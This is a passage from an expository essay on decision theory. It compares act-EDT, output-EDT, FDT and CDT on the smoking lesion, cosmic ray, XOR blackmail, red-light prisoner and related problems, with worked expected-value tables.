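Smoking scores higher by p × $1,000, which is the value of smoking multiplied by the chance that F_S controls what she does. The lesion is equally probable in both lines because it doesn't depend on what F_S returns.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not assign numbers to p and q or evaluate output-EDT. To compare the theories, let p be 0.5 and q be 0, and suppose that before deliberating, the agent assigns a 0.5 probability to F_S returning "smoke", whether or not she has the lesion.

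Under act-EDT, she asks what her smoking would indicate. Only people with the lesion smoke in this model, so if she smokes, she has it, and her score is $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The probability that she has the lesion and refrains is 0.25, and the probability that she doesn't have it is 0.5, so she refrains with probability 0.75. If she refrains, her chance of having the lesion is therefore one third, and her score is ⅓ × $10,000 + ⅔ × $990,000, or about $663,333.

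Under output-EDT, she conditions on what F_S returns. A mathematical function returns the same thing whether or not anyone has a lesion, so its output is no evidence about the lesion. Output-EDT therefore gives the same scores as FDT.

| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Act-EDT | $11,000 | $663,333 |
| Output-EDT | $500,500 | $500,000 |
| FDT | $500,500 | $500,000 |
| CDT | $501,000 | $500,000 |

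Under CDT, the full $1,000 counts in favour of smoking because the agent intervenes on the act itself, and so gets the pleasure of smoking whichever function she runs.

So in the model built by FDT's inventors, the smoking lesion separates FDT from act-EDT but not from output-EDT. Four premises together guarantee that FDT and act-EDT agree, and the one that fails here is that her act always equals the output. Without the lesion, her act comes from F_R instead. The equality between output-EDT and FDT does not need that premise.

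The agreement does not depend much on the numbers. The prior chance that F_S returns "smoke" does not affect either score, as long as it is neither 0 nor 1. If the agent thought that the two functions tended to return the same thing, or different things, learning what F_S returns would change q, but q affects only the $1,000 for smoking, not the chance of cancer. Even if she were certain that F_R always returned the opposite of F_S, smoking and refraining would tie under output-EDT.

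Output-EDT would refrain while FDT smokes only if something influenced both the output of F_S and the cancer. No physical condition can do this, but another logical or mathematical fact might, and the Troll Bridge puzzle relies on such a fact.

### Named and described algorithms

The agreement depends on what "my algorithm" refers to. In the table, F is the output of one particular program, F_S, which anyone could identify by its code. But an agent who does not know which program she runs might naturally take "my algorithm returns 'smoke'" to mean that whichever program she runs returns "smoke". Let D be the output of her algorithm in this sense, where she can identify the algorithm only as the one she runs.

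D is evidence of the lesion because the lesion helps determine which program produces D. In this model D also always matches her act, so conditioning on D gives the same scores as act-EDT, $11,000 for smoking and about $663,333 for refraining. Output-EDT therefore now refrains too, because refraining scores higher.

Intervening on D gives a different answer, because it sets what her algorithm returns without changing her 0.5 chance of having the lesion. Smoking then scores $501,000 and refraining $500,000. The intervention cuts the back-door path that runs from D through the lesion to the cancer, while conditioning leaves it open. A functional theorist who worked with D could still take one box in Newcomb's problem by drawing an arrow from D to the forecast. She would then one-box and smoke, while an evidential agent conditioning on the same variable would one-box and refrain. Anyone who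 thinks the two theories are distinct could reasonably point to this disagreement.

However, it is not a disagreement with FDT as published. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the variable is the output of a specified program run on specified inputs. If we keep that variable and switch only from intervening to conditioning, the verdict stays the same. A counterexample requires changing the variable as well.

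An evidential theorist might have a good reason not to condition on what a named program returns, because that can mean conditioning on a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares set output-EDT aside for this reason. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report on the FDT paper, Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option in this problem. That proposition is contingent, because there are possible agents who choose that option. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not say why they assume the agent is certain she follows FDT and hold this fixed in every hypothetical. The smoking lesion suggests one reason. If an evidential agent conditions on the kind of agent she is, she conditions on something a lesion can influence. She avoids reasoning about impossibilities, but she also gives up the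 agreement with FDT.

Dai's original theory uses a named algorithm, the agent's own source code. MacDermott and colleagues' updateless EDT conditions on a decision rule, which a lesion could influence. This may explain why the two theories seem to disagree on the smoking lesion.

In the FDT paper's model, the agent uses F_S to make her decision but does not know that F_S is her own program. If she knew, she could work out that she has the lesion. It is hard to say how she could pick out the right variable without knowing it is hers. Dai's approach avoids this difficulty because his agent can know what her code is without updating on the fact that she is running it. In that case, p is the prior probability that the lesion would give someone this code. If she does update, p becomes 1, and smoking still pays more, $11,000 against $10,000.

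*operationalizing fdt* calls the smoking lesion "extremely confusing" and declines to say whether EDT smokes. Its author suspects that the answer depends on which part of her algorithm the agent identifies with and whether she knows what her algorithm is. In the two sets of scores above, the same rule, given the same beliefs, favours smoking by $500 or refraining by more than $650,000, depending on these two factors.

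### The cosmic ray

Yudkowsky and Soares have a simpler case in which the agent's act may differ from her decision. It grew out of an older objection to EDT. If an agent can take $1 or $100 and is certain she will take the $1, then under EDT she should take it, because the expected utility of taking the $100 is undefined. A defender of EDT can reply that nobody should be completely certain, since a cosmic ray might hit her brain and make her take the $100.

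In the cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if this happens, she must pay $1,000 for a check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. If she takes the $100, a ray has probably hit her, so she expects to pay for the check-up and end up $900 worse off. Under act-EDT she therefore takes the $1, which makes her belief about herself true.

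Let F be the output of her algorithm. Suppose the chance of a ray is 1 in 1,000, and she gives F a 1 in 1,000 chance of being "take $100". She could then end up taking the $100 in two equally likely ways. Either her algorithm returns "take $100" and no ray hits her, or it returns "take $1" and a ray reverses it. If she takes the $100, there is a 50% chance that a ray hit her and she owes $1,000, so the act-EDT score of taking it is $100 − $500 = −$400. Taking the $1 is almost no evidence of a ray, so its score is about $1.

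Under output-EDT, she conditions on F instead. If F is "take $100", she gets $100 with probability 0.999. Otherwise a ray makes her take the $1 and pay for the check-up, which leaves her $999 down, so her average is $98.90. If F is "take $1", her average is about $0.10. Nothing influences both F and the ray, so FDT gives the same averages.

| | Take $1 | Take $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Act-EDT | $1.00 | −$400 |
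| Output-EDT | $0.10 | $98.90 |
| FDT | $0.10 | $98.90 |

Act-EDT does not always go wrong here. If the agent initially thinks the two outputs are equally likely, neither act is evidence of a ray, so she takes the $100. If she is nearly sure she will take the $100, taking the $1 would be evidence of a ray, so she again takes the $100. She takes the $1 only if the probability she assigns to aiming for the $100 is less than about nine times the probability of a ray. The case therefore shows that an evidential agent can get stuck with a bad expectation about herself, but it does not show that she has to form one.

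FDT and output-EDT both avoid this trap, but output-EDT still has the problem that the cosmic ray was supposed to solve. If the agent is certain that her algorithm returns "take $1", the possibility of a cosmic ray does not help her evaluate the other option, because a ray could change what she does but not what her algorithm returns.

The distinction between named and described algorithms matters here too. A ray that hits the brain arguably changes what the brain computes. If "the output of my algorithm" describes the result of whatever her brain computes, damage included, that output always matches her act. Conditioning on it then makes taking the $100 evidence of a ray, so output-EDT takes the $1. An evidential theorist can naturally reply that the agent is deciding what to conclude, not whether something will later interfere with her conclusion. But anyone who gives this reply is adopting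 output-EDT with a named algorithm.

### The tickle defence

Evidential theorists had an answer to the smoking lesion long before anyone proposed conditioning on algorithms. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) traces it to Eells and Jeffrey. A "tickle" is a feeling that reliably indicates some hidden state of the world. Once the agent has felt it, her act gives her no further information about that state. Eells argued that a reflective agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires always works like a tickle. He assumed that a common cause can influence a rational person's act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best, so if she already knows what she believes and wants, her act gives her no further evidence about the cause.

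This works well in the model with two functions. An agent who notices that she loves smoking can infer that she has the lesion. Her act-EDT scores are then $11,000 for smoking and $10,000 for refraining, so she smokes. An agent who notices that she mildly dislikes smoking can infer that she does not have the lesion, and she refrains to save $1. In each case act-EDT agrees with FDT. Smoking and cancer are still correlated in the population, but neither agent learns anything about her own health from her choice.

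The tickle defence may not support the claim that FDT is just EDT, because it also applies to Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent who uses it to justify smoking also takes two boxes, since one-boxing is no longer good news if her beliefs and desires already give her all the evidence about the prediction that her act could provide. FDT recommends both smoking and one-boxing, whereas act-EDT recommends only one-boxing without the defence and only smoking with it.

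Whether the defence leads to two-boxing depends on how deliberation works. Huttegger describes a model by Skyrms in which the agent grows more confident that she will choose whichever option currently scores higher. As she becomes surer of her choice, the correlation between her act and the million shrinks. If she starts undecided, one-boxing scores higher, so she becomes more confident that she will one-box. But as she nears certainty, the correlation becomes so weak that the extra $1,000 outweighs it, and her confidence falls again. She settles just short of deciding to take one box. Huttegger objects that she has no reason to stop reflecting there, because her act is still evidence about the forecast and she could learn more about herself. In his model she continues until the correlation is gone, and then takes both boxes.

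He accepts that this will not happen if she thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out by reflection. Her act can then remain evidence about the forecast whatever she learns about her beliefs and desires. He regards such an agent as compromised because she believes that hidden factors influence her choice.

That description fits some predictors better than others. A predictor who simulates the agent's reasoning need not exploit any hidden influence on her, because the predictor may just have finished the same calculation earlier. The agent can know all her beliefs and desires, and even her decision rule, without yet knowing what they lead to, just as someone can know the numbers in a sum before adding them up. Until she finishes the calculation, its result is evidence about the forecast but not about the lesion, since she already knows from her desires whether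 she has it. An evidential agent who scores her options at this stage smokes and takes one box, as FDT recommends. If she waits until she knows what she will choose, her choice no longer gives her evidence about the forecast either. So the tickle defence supports the collapse only if the agent knows what she wants while still uncertain what her algorithm will return.

David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent who knows herself never faces a Newcomb problem, but he objected to the defence because he thought decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. Such an agent might not know how strong her desires are, as in the smoking lesion model, or something other than her beliefs and desires might influence her choice, as in the cosmic ray case. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best version of each decision theory, and that any theory is hard to follow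 for someone who lacks the information it requires.

Self-knowledge does not help with the cosmic ray, because the defence assumes that the common cause works through the agent's reasons, and a ray bypasses them. Suppose she can tell by introspection that she has settled on taking the $1. Taking the $100 would then prove that a ray had hit her, so under act-EDT she would be more afraid to take it than before.

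The defence also fails in cases without hidden causes of this kind. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a prisoner whose captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him. He has just seen a red light, which usually means torture. He can pay $1 to make sure that the light shows red in any later round, and since his memory is wiped between rounds, he may already have paid in an earlier one. If he would pay, seeing red is weaker evidence of torture, so under act-EDT he pays, although this does nothing to protect him. He does so even if he knows exactly what he believes and wants. Output-EDT avoids this problem because an agent who has not updated on the red light gives torture a probability of one half whether or not his algorithm returns "pay". The error comes from the way act-EDT combines the choice with an observation.

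### Why the proponents gave the case up

After formalising the smoking lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon it. They accept Eells's objection that the problem is contrived because the agent has to choose without knowing what she wants. Their own, stronger criticism is that the evidential agent's probability distribution "lies to her". If everyone in the population follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion. For her beliefs to be accurate, the people around her must decide by some other method, and she must be unaware of this.

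The same criticism applies to the numbers above. An act-EDT agent gives F_S a 0.5 chance of returning "smoke" and then refrains. If F_S is the function she runs, that chance was really 0, so her $663,333 rests on a mistake about herself. The verdicts of FDT and output-EDT don't depend on the 0.5, because it cancels out. The case is therefore weak evidence even against act-EDT, although it appears in the paper's abstract and an earlier passage cites it as independent evidence of EDT's irrationality. *Smoking Lesion* also calls the problem "needlessly confusing", but on the separate ground that readers have to forget that smoking really does cause cancer. The entry recommends an equivalent problem about toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection.

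### Demski's robots

The AI researcher Abram Demski agreed that the original problem is inconsistent and tried to repair it. He wanted to know whether any problem requires an updateless agent to also reason causally.

In his version, a factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Each robot has one module that stores its beliefs and another that uses those beliefs and the robot's values to choose an act. The beliefs module has no access to the robot's values or to the other module's workings, so there is no tickle. Each robot also tries every option at random a small fraction of the time, so no act has a probability of zero.

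If these robots follow act-EDT, their behaviour must settle at a point where their beliefs about one another are accurate. Smoke-lovers cannot smoke only by accident, because smoking would then be no evidence of being on the list, and they would all start smoking. They also cannot always smoke, because smoking would then almost guarantee destruction, and they would stop. Demski concludes that smoke-lovers smoke slightly more often than the random rate, just often enough for the pleasure to balance the bad news. With his payoffs, the two balance when smoking raises a robot's chance of being a smoke-lover by 10 percentage points. If the random rate is 1%, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time.

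This looks like a mistake, since refraining does not save any robot from the hunter, and under CDT the smoke-lovers would smoke. The robots' beliefs are also accurate, so the objection that the problem gives the evidential agent false beliefs no longer applies. Demski adds that making the robots updateless does not help, because they have no observation to set aside. He therefore thought the case might show that causal reasoning is needed after all.

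Whether this case counts against output-EDT again depends on what the robot conditions on. Ignoring the random acts, suppose it conditions on F, the output of the program that smoke-lovers run. If F is "smoke", half of the robots smoke and are destroyed, and the other half refrain and survive. By a smoke-lover's values this averages −45, compared with −50 if F is "refrain", so output-EDT and FDT both choose smoking. If the robot instead conditions on the output of whichever program it runs, that output is evidence about the list, and output-EDT makes the same mistake as act-EDT. The repair therefore corrects the inaccurate beliefs but does not resolve the ambiguity about "my algorithm".

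One reply to Demski was that the same kind of ignorance can lead to a bad choice under CDT. Suppose the robots no longer care about being destroyed, and a smoke-lover values smoking at +10 if the hunter is coming but at −90 if it will survive to suffer the after-effects. The hunter still destroys exactly the smoke-lovers, and the other robots never want to smoke. A smoke-lover that thinks there is a 50% chance that it is one calculates under CDT that smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so it refrains. Under EDT, it reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it will get the +10 if it smokes. It therefore smokes and ends up better off than it would under CDT.

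Not everyone accepted this as a fault in CDT. One response recast the numbers as a story about a magic sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones. Someone who doesn't know whether she is good, and who thinks most people are evil, seems right to leave the sword alone. If she feels a warm glow at the thought of wielding it, she has learned something about herself, but she isn't supposed to have that information in this problem.

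A more basic objection was that the robots' calculation is inconsistent. A smoke-lover considers that it may be the other type, but it still values every outcome as a smoke-lover would. If it were unsure of its values, it should use each type's values in the cases where it is that type. All the robots would then do the same calculation and make the same choice, so smoking would no longer be evidence of a robot's type. With Demski's numbers, smoking averages −45.5 and refraining −50, so every robot would smoke under EDT too.

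Another reply compared the formulas for an agent who can observe all of her internal states just before her decision theory starts to calculate. In a suitable graph, only those states have arrows into the output. Once she knows them, no back-door path is open, so conditioning on the output gives the same result as intervening on it. On this view, the robots' trouble comes from the separation between their two modules, and an agent without that separation would do equally well with either operation. Demski found this plausible but not obvious, because it assumes that a graph containing logical facts would have this structure.

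## Testing blackmail cases: what the agent does with her evidence

Blackmail problems test the no-update premise because the agent reads a letter before she chooses, whereas Demski's robots have nothing to observe beforehand.

### A letter about termites

The best-known case is XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised in 2015. The name comes from "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor, who is never wrong, finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. The agent has just received the letter, which explains this rule.

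Suppose that before the letter came, she thought there was a 10% chance of termites. Under act-EDT, she updates on the letter and pays. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000.

Under FDT, she considers F, the output of her algorithm when it reads the letter. If F is "pay", there is a 10% chance that she has termites, gets no letter and loses $1,000,000, and a 90% chance that the letter comes and she pays $1,000. Her average loss is $100,900. If F is "refuse", the chance of termites is still 10% and she never pays, so her average loss is $100,000, and she refuses. Nothing influences both F and the termites, so output-EDT gives the same averages.

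| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Act-EDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Output-EDT | −$100,900 | −$100,000 |
| FDT | −$100,900 | −$100,000 |
| Output-EDT after updating on the letter | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

In the last row, the agent conditions on both F and the letter, and she pays, as she would under act-EDT. So FDT and act-EDT disagree here because of updating, and replacing the act with the algorithm's output makes no difference on its own.

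Paying does not change the chance of termites, which is 10% both for people who would pay and for people who would refuse. The choice affects only who gets letters. Someone who would pay gets one 90% of the time, always when her house has no termites, while someone who would refuse gets one 10% of the time, always when her house is infested. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who knows an agent follows act-EDT can reliably extract money from her by sending her well-chosen good news.

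A causal agent also refuses, although she has updated on the letter. She thinks termites are equally likely whether or not she pays, so paying just costs her $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking agents who refused and had termites what would have happened if they had paid. A causal agent answers that she would still have received the letter, which implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. A functional agent answers that no letter would have come. An output-EDT agent gives the same answer, because if she has termites and her algorithm returns "pay", the predictor sends nothing.

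Intervening on F is not enough to avoid paying. If the agent sets F to "pay" and then takes the letter into account, she concludes that her house has no termites, since the predictor sends letters to payers only when they have none. She therefore pays, as an evidential agent who has updated on the letter would.

### Self-knowledge does not help

The tickle defence, which let act-EDT handle the smoking lesion, does not work here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the agent pays the blackmailer even if she knows herself perfectly. Her act is evidence about termites because of the letter, which is true only if her house is sound and she pays, or it is infested and she refuses. No hidden cause works through her desires, so examining them does not weaken the evidence.

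Richard Jeffrey proposed a different safeguard, called ratification, which an option passes if it still looks best to an agent who expects to choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying passes, because an agent who is nearly sure she will pay still thinks that refusing would mean termites. If she is instead nearly sure she will refuse, she expects termites but still thinks that paying would mean she had none, so she changes her mind. She sticks to refusing only if she gives paying a probability of zero and therefore cannot consider it. Following Joyce, Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory is a poor guide if it works only once somebody else has found the best option and convinced the agent that she will take it.

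The result for ratification depends on whether the letter is reliable about the agent's decision or about her act, a distinction Jeffrey drew. In the problem as stated, it is reliable about her act. If it were reliable only about her decision, an agent who had decided to pay could infer that her house was sound and then keep her money, so paying would fail the test and refusing would pass.

### Demands that work as threats

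In XOR blackmail, the predictor cannot affect the termites. Soares and Fallenstein also described a mechanical blackmail in which the harm depends on the agent's response. A blackmailer has information that would cost both of them $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She can predict the agent perfectly, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives a notice that it is running.

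Under both act-EDT and CDT, she pays, because she now has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Under FDT, she reasons that if her algorithm returned "refuse" on reading the notice, the blackmailer would never have run the program. Her expected loss is therefore $0 if she refuses and $1,000 if she pays. Output-EDT gives the same figures.

If the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer, refusing costs the agent e × $1,000,000 on average, where e is the error rate. She should therefore refuse if e is below 0.1% and pay if it is above. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the rate is 0.09% and refusing costs $900 on average, so a functional agent refuses even after she receives the notice and faces a real loss of $1,000,000. They add that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 at the lower rate.

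FDT sometimes recommends giving in to such demands. Suppose a predictor writes to every householder once a year asking for $1,000, having already put termites in the houses of those who will refuse. Whether a house has termites now depends on F, so an agent pays under FDT and under both evidential theories. A causal agent refuses because the termites are either there already or not, and ends up with an infested house.

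| | XOR blackmail | Mechanical blackmail | Predictor who infests houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-EDT | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| CDT | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Output-EDT | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

### Committing in advance

An evidential theorist can reply that an agent who follows act-EDT would never have agreed in advance to pay. If she hears about the termite scheme before any letter arrives, her average loss is $100,900 if she would pay and $100,000 if she would refuse, so she would pay up to $900 to bind herself to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evidential and causal agents would both pay for such a commitment against the mechanical blackmailer.

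The reply works only if she hears about the scheme in time and has some way to bind herself. If the letter takes her by surprise, she still pays under act-EDT. Giving this reply also means conceding a good deal to the critics, because an agent who would spend money to stop herself from following a theory has some reason to doubt its advice. Evidential theorists make the same complaint about causal agents who would bind themselves to take one box.

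She could instead make one general commitment to respond to every observation as she would have wanted to beforehand. But if she keeps it, she no longer follows act-EDT and behaves as output-EDT recommends. This reply therefore gives up standard evidential theory in favor of the updateless version.

The word "beforehand" is a problem for both output-EDT and FDT. There may never have been a time when the agent understood how the predictor worked but had not yet seen the letter. If she uses the beliefs she had before she saw the letter, she may have to use those she held as a child, when her opinions about everything else were poor. Both theories need prior probabilities, and neither formula determines which ones to use.

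### Being part of the prediction

Another reply is that the agent may not be entitled to update on the letter in the way that leads her to pay. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, considers predictors who forecast people's choices by simulating them. A simulation is useful only if the simulated person cannot tell that she is in one, so anyone who reads the letter should wonder whether she is the real householder or a simulation. Treutlein argues that this makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless", because she does not know her position in the problem.

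Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation of the agent reading the letter, and both the simulated agent and the real one care about the real house. Then someone, real or simulated, reads the letter whether or not there are termites. If the agent updates only by ruling out possible worlds in which nobody has her evidence, she rules out no worlds. The chance of termites stays at 10% whatever she does, so she refuses to pay, just as she would under output-EDT.

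However, many philosophers think she should also give more weight to worlds that contain more people in her position. If she pays, there are two readers when the house is sound, one real and one simulated, and only the simulated one when it is infested. The chance of termites is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 1.8), or about 5.3%. If she refuses, there are two readers when the house is infested and one when it is sound, so the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18.2%. Her average loss is about $53,600 if she pays and $181,800 if she refuses, so she pays after all. Extra simulations weaken the effect because the real reader becomes a smaller share of all readers, but it would take about 200 of them to make her refuse.

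The reply also fails if the predictor does not use simulations. If the forecast comes from studying the past behaviour of the agent, or people very like her, she has no reason to think she is part of the forecast. Even if she is in a simulation, an agent who cares only about her own future has no reason to care about somebody else's termites. Under output-EDT, she refuses without any of these assumptions, as long as the forecast depends on F.

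### Counting evidence twice

Giving more weight to worlds with more people in the agent's position can make an evidential agent choose badly even in an ordinary bet. Suppose she gives a 50% probability to an arithmetical statement, X, and then checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator indicates that X is true. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if X is true and costs $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, she would lose about $9 on average by taking the bet.

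Now suppose that the universe is so large that it contains N copies of her facing the same choice, and she cares about their total winnings. If X is true, the 0.99N copies whose calculators gave the right answer will all bet if she does, and together they win $0.99N. If X is false, the 0.01N copies with wrong answers will bet and lose $10N between them. Having updated, she gives these outcomes probabilities of 99% and 1%, so betting has an expected value of

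0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ $0.88N.

She takes the bet and would accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1, as someone who is 99.99% sure of X would.

She mistakenly uses the calculator's answer twice, first to raise her probability for X to 99% and again to work out how many of her copies would bet in each case. If she leaves her probability for X at 50%, betting has an expected value of 0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N, a loss of about $4.5N, and she declines. Counting the copies already takes the calculator's answer into account, so an evidential agent who cares about her copies has a reason not to update, whatever she thinks about blackmail.

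*operationalizing fdt*, which Vivek Hebbar posted in March 2026, extends the point to FDT. An FDT agent also counts what many agents do as the result of a single decision, so she would make the same mistake if she updated. Hebbar therefore recommends that neither kind of agent update on observations, though he would have preferred a theory that fitted the ordinary practice of updating on evidence.

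This argument supports output-EDT only for some agents. If the agent cares only about her own winnings, she wins or loses once. The calculator's answer then affects her expected winnings only through her probability for X, so she can update on that answer and still decline the bet. The recipient of the termite letter might well be selfish too, in which case double counting gives her no reason to refuse to pay.

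### The prisoner and the red light

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a prisoner, John, who can pay $1 to rig a red light. The case involves no predictor or copies. John goes through two rounds, and his memory is wiped after each. In each round, the light shows red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails, which means torture, and with 10% probability if it landed heads. Otherwise it shows green. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he has just seen red.

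If he does not pay, he should expect a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, he may be looking at a light that he rigged himself in the first round, so red is weaker evidence of torture. How much weaker depends on what he has learned, which is disputed. On one view, he has learned only that he sees red at least once. Whether or not he pays, he has a 59% chance of seeing red at least once, and if he does see it, his chance of torture is about 84%. So on this view he gains nothing by paying, even under act-EDT.

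Most philosophers who work on such problems reject this view, and Isaacs and Levinstein also adapt their case so that it does not matter whether the view is right. A second coin determines which round has a bright light and which has a dim one. John then never has the same experience twice, and the main theories of updating agree about what he should believe. If he sees a dim red light, his chance of torture is 90% if he does not pay and about 86.7% if he does. Paying costs him at most $2, so under act-EDT he pays if torture is worse for him than losing about $60.

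People who pay are tortured just as often as people who do not. John's payment only adds red lights, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a migraine sufferer paying a forecasting company to send false alarms along with its real warnings. They accept that XOR blackmail also supports David Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news, but they think their case supports it better because John predicts only himself and tampers directly with the signal.

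John refuses under CDT and FDT. He also refuses under output-EDT, because the chance of torture is the same whatever F is, and he spends $1.09 on average over the two rounds if F is "pay". He does not need to work out which round he is in. If he updated on the light as well as conditioning on F, he would again compare 86.7% with 90%, and would pay. The case is therefore a good argument against act-EDT, the theory Isaacs and Levinstein set out to criticise, but not against output-EDT.

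### What should she condition on?

An evidential agent who does not update still has to condition on something, but she can't use "I pay" because she may never receive the letter. *Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant 2017) considers an agent who assigns probabilities only to observations, acts and outcomes, with no variable for what her algorithm returns. She wants to suppose that she would do a certain thing given a certain observation. This supposition is a constraint on her probabilities rather than an ordinary event, so the usual definition of conditional probability does not apply.

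Garrabrant looks for the new set of probabilities that meets the condition while differing as little as possible from the old set. He measures the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure whose value depends on which set is compared to which. In one direction it becomes infinite, so the new probabilities have to approach the condition as a limit. He finds three natural rules, which can give different answers.

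Garrabrant illustrates the three rules with two observations and two acts, where all four combinations are equally likely. Suppose the agent conditions on taking the first act if she makes the first observation. Under two of the rules, she gives zero probability to the first observation with the second act and spreads the lost probability evenly over the other three combinations. The probability of the first observation then falls from a half to a third. Under the third rule, it stays at a half, and she is certain to take the first act if she makes that observation. Garrabrant prefers this rule because it seems wrong for a choice of act to change the probability of what the agent sees. But in the transparent Newcomb problem, what she sees depends on how she would respond, and an agent who follows this rule can never take that into account.

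Both approaches also go wrong in XOR blackmail. Suppose the agent thinks, before any letter comes, that she is equally likely to be someone who would pay or someone who would refuse. The chance that the letter comes and she pays is then 45%, the chance that it comes and she refuses is 5%, and the chance that it does not come is 50%. The table shows the chance of termites under each way of conditioning.

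| | Supposing she would pay | Supposing she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out the excluded combination | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Keeping the probability of the letter fixed | 5% | 55% |
| Conditioning on F | 10% | 10% |

She pays in the first two rows and refuses in the third. So an evidential agent can decline to update on the letter and still pay. She refuses under output-EDT because F is a fact about her algorithm that holds even if no letter comes, and the predictor's decision depends on that fact.

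As a partial remedy, Garrabrant suggests conditioning on the responses of every instance of the agent at once, including the one in the predictor's head. This allows one instance to affect what another sees. He finds it unsatisfying because the agent would have to know in advance where all her copies are. She doesn't have to list them if she uses F, but she still needs probabilities for how the rest of the world varies with F.

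### Cutting and forgetting

XOR blackmail, mechanical blackmail and John's red light separate FDT from act-EDT, but none of them separates it from output-EDT. To find a case that does, we can return to the two operations that *operationalizing fdt* distinguishes, cutting the arrows into the choice and forgetting observations downstream of it. An agent can do either, both or neither, which gives a two-by-two table. Hebbar uses this table to compare verdicts in the hitchhiker problem and in a purely logical version of XOR blackmail, where the agent burns $10 instead of paying the predictor. The table below compares verdicts in the termite letter and this logical version.

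| | Keeps downstream observations | Forgets downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts incoming arrows | Pays for the termite letter, keeps the $10 | Refuses the termite letter, keeps the $10 |
| Leaves incoming arrows | Pays for the termite letter, burns the $10 | Refuses the termite letter, burns the $10 |

Ordinary EDT is in the bottom left cell, FDT in the top right, and output-EDT in the bottom right. Forgetting determines what the agent does about the termite letter, and cutting determines what she does with the $10.

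In the logical version, the agent proved early in life, before she had ever thought about updating, that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money would not cause her to survive, even in the extended sense in which FDT's graphs allow one logical fact to depend on another. Nobody has sent her a letter, and her choice influences nothing she has observed, so she has no downstream evidence to forget.

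Suppose that staying alive is worth $1,000,000 to her and that she initially thinks she is as likely to burn the money as to keep it. If she conditions on burning it, she is sure to live and loses only $10. If she conditions on keeping it, she is sure to die soon and loses $1,000,000. Under output-EDT, she therefore burns the $10. Under FDT, she cuts any back-door path between her choice and her death. Her chance of dying soon is then 50% either way, so she keeps the money because her expected loss is $500,000 if she keeps it and $500,010 if she burns it.

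If such a case can arise, output-EDT and FDT really do disagree about it. Hebbar doubts that it can. In the termite case, an honest predictor tells the agent that exactly one of two things is true, and she updates on the message. An agent who never updates on observations cannot learn it that way, and Hebbar finds it hard to see how she could deduce it by logic alone unless burning the money actually influenced whether she died.

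The statement could be proved by proving each half separately, for example that she will burn the $10 and that she will not die soon. But then she already knows what she will do, so she gives the other option a probability of zero, and output-EDT has no score for it. For the theories to disagree, the proof has to connect her choice with her death while leaving both open, and her death must not depend on her choice. A third mathematical fact that determined both would connect them in this way, but nobody has explained how such a fact could determine whether a particular person burns $10.

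An evidential agent who has such a proof might still decline to use it. Before she found it, she presumably saw no link between burning money and dying, and with those earlier probabilities she would have committed to keeping the $10. Declining to use the proof, which Hebbar lists as one possible response, extends the updateless approach from observations to logic. If output-EDT includes this extension, the disagreement with FDT disappears again.

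Double counting gives some support to this extension, because it can happen with proofs too. Suppose there are two mathematical statements, each with an independent 50% chance of being true. Half of an agent's many copies try to prove the first and half the second, and every copy who tries to prove a true statement succeeds. A copy who has proved one statement assigns a 50% probability to both being true. If both are, every copy has a proof and wins by betting that both are true. If only one is, half of the copies have a proof and lose. An agent who cares about the copies' total winnings will therefore stake $2 to win $1, although only an even bet is fair.

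But an agent cannot set aside everything she has worked out, because she needs some of it to calculate the value of her options. Hebbar suggests that she update to some extent on logical arguments but never on observations. She would then have to treat a sum done in her head differently from the same sum done on a calculator, a distinction Hebbar calls "arbitrary and ugly".

He also mentions that, even if the case is impossible, we may think our judgement about whether to burn the money should not depend on whether anyone could really face the choice. Someone who thinks this can use the case to argue that the two theories value options differently. But the case is much weaker evidence that the theories ever give different advice to an agent in a situation she could actually face.

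## Testing games between agents who reason alike but not identically

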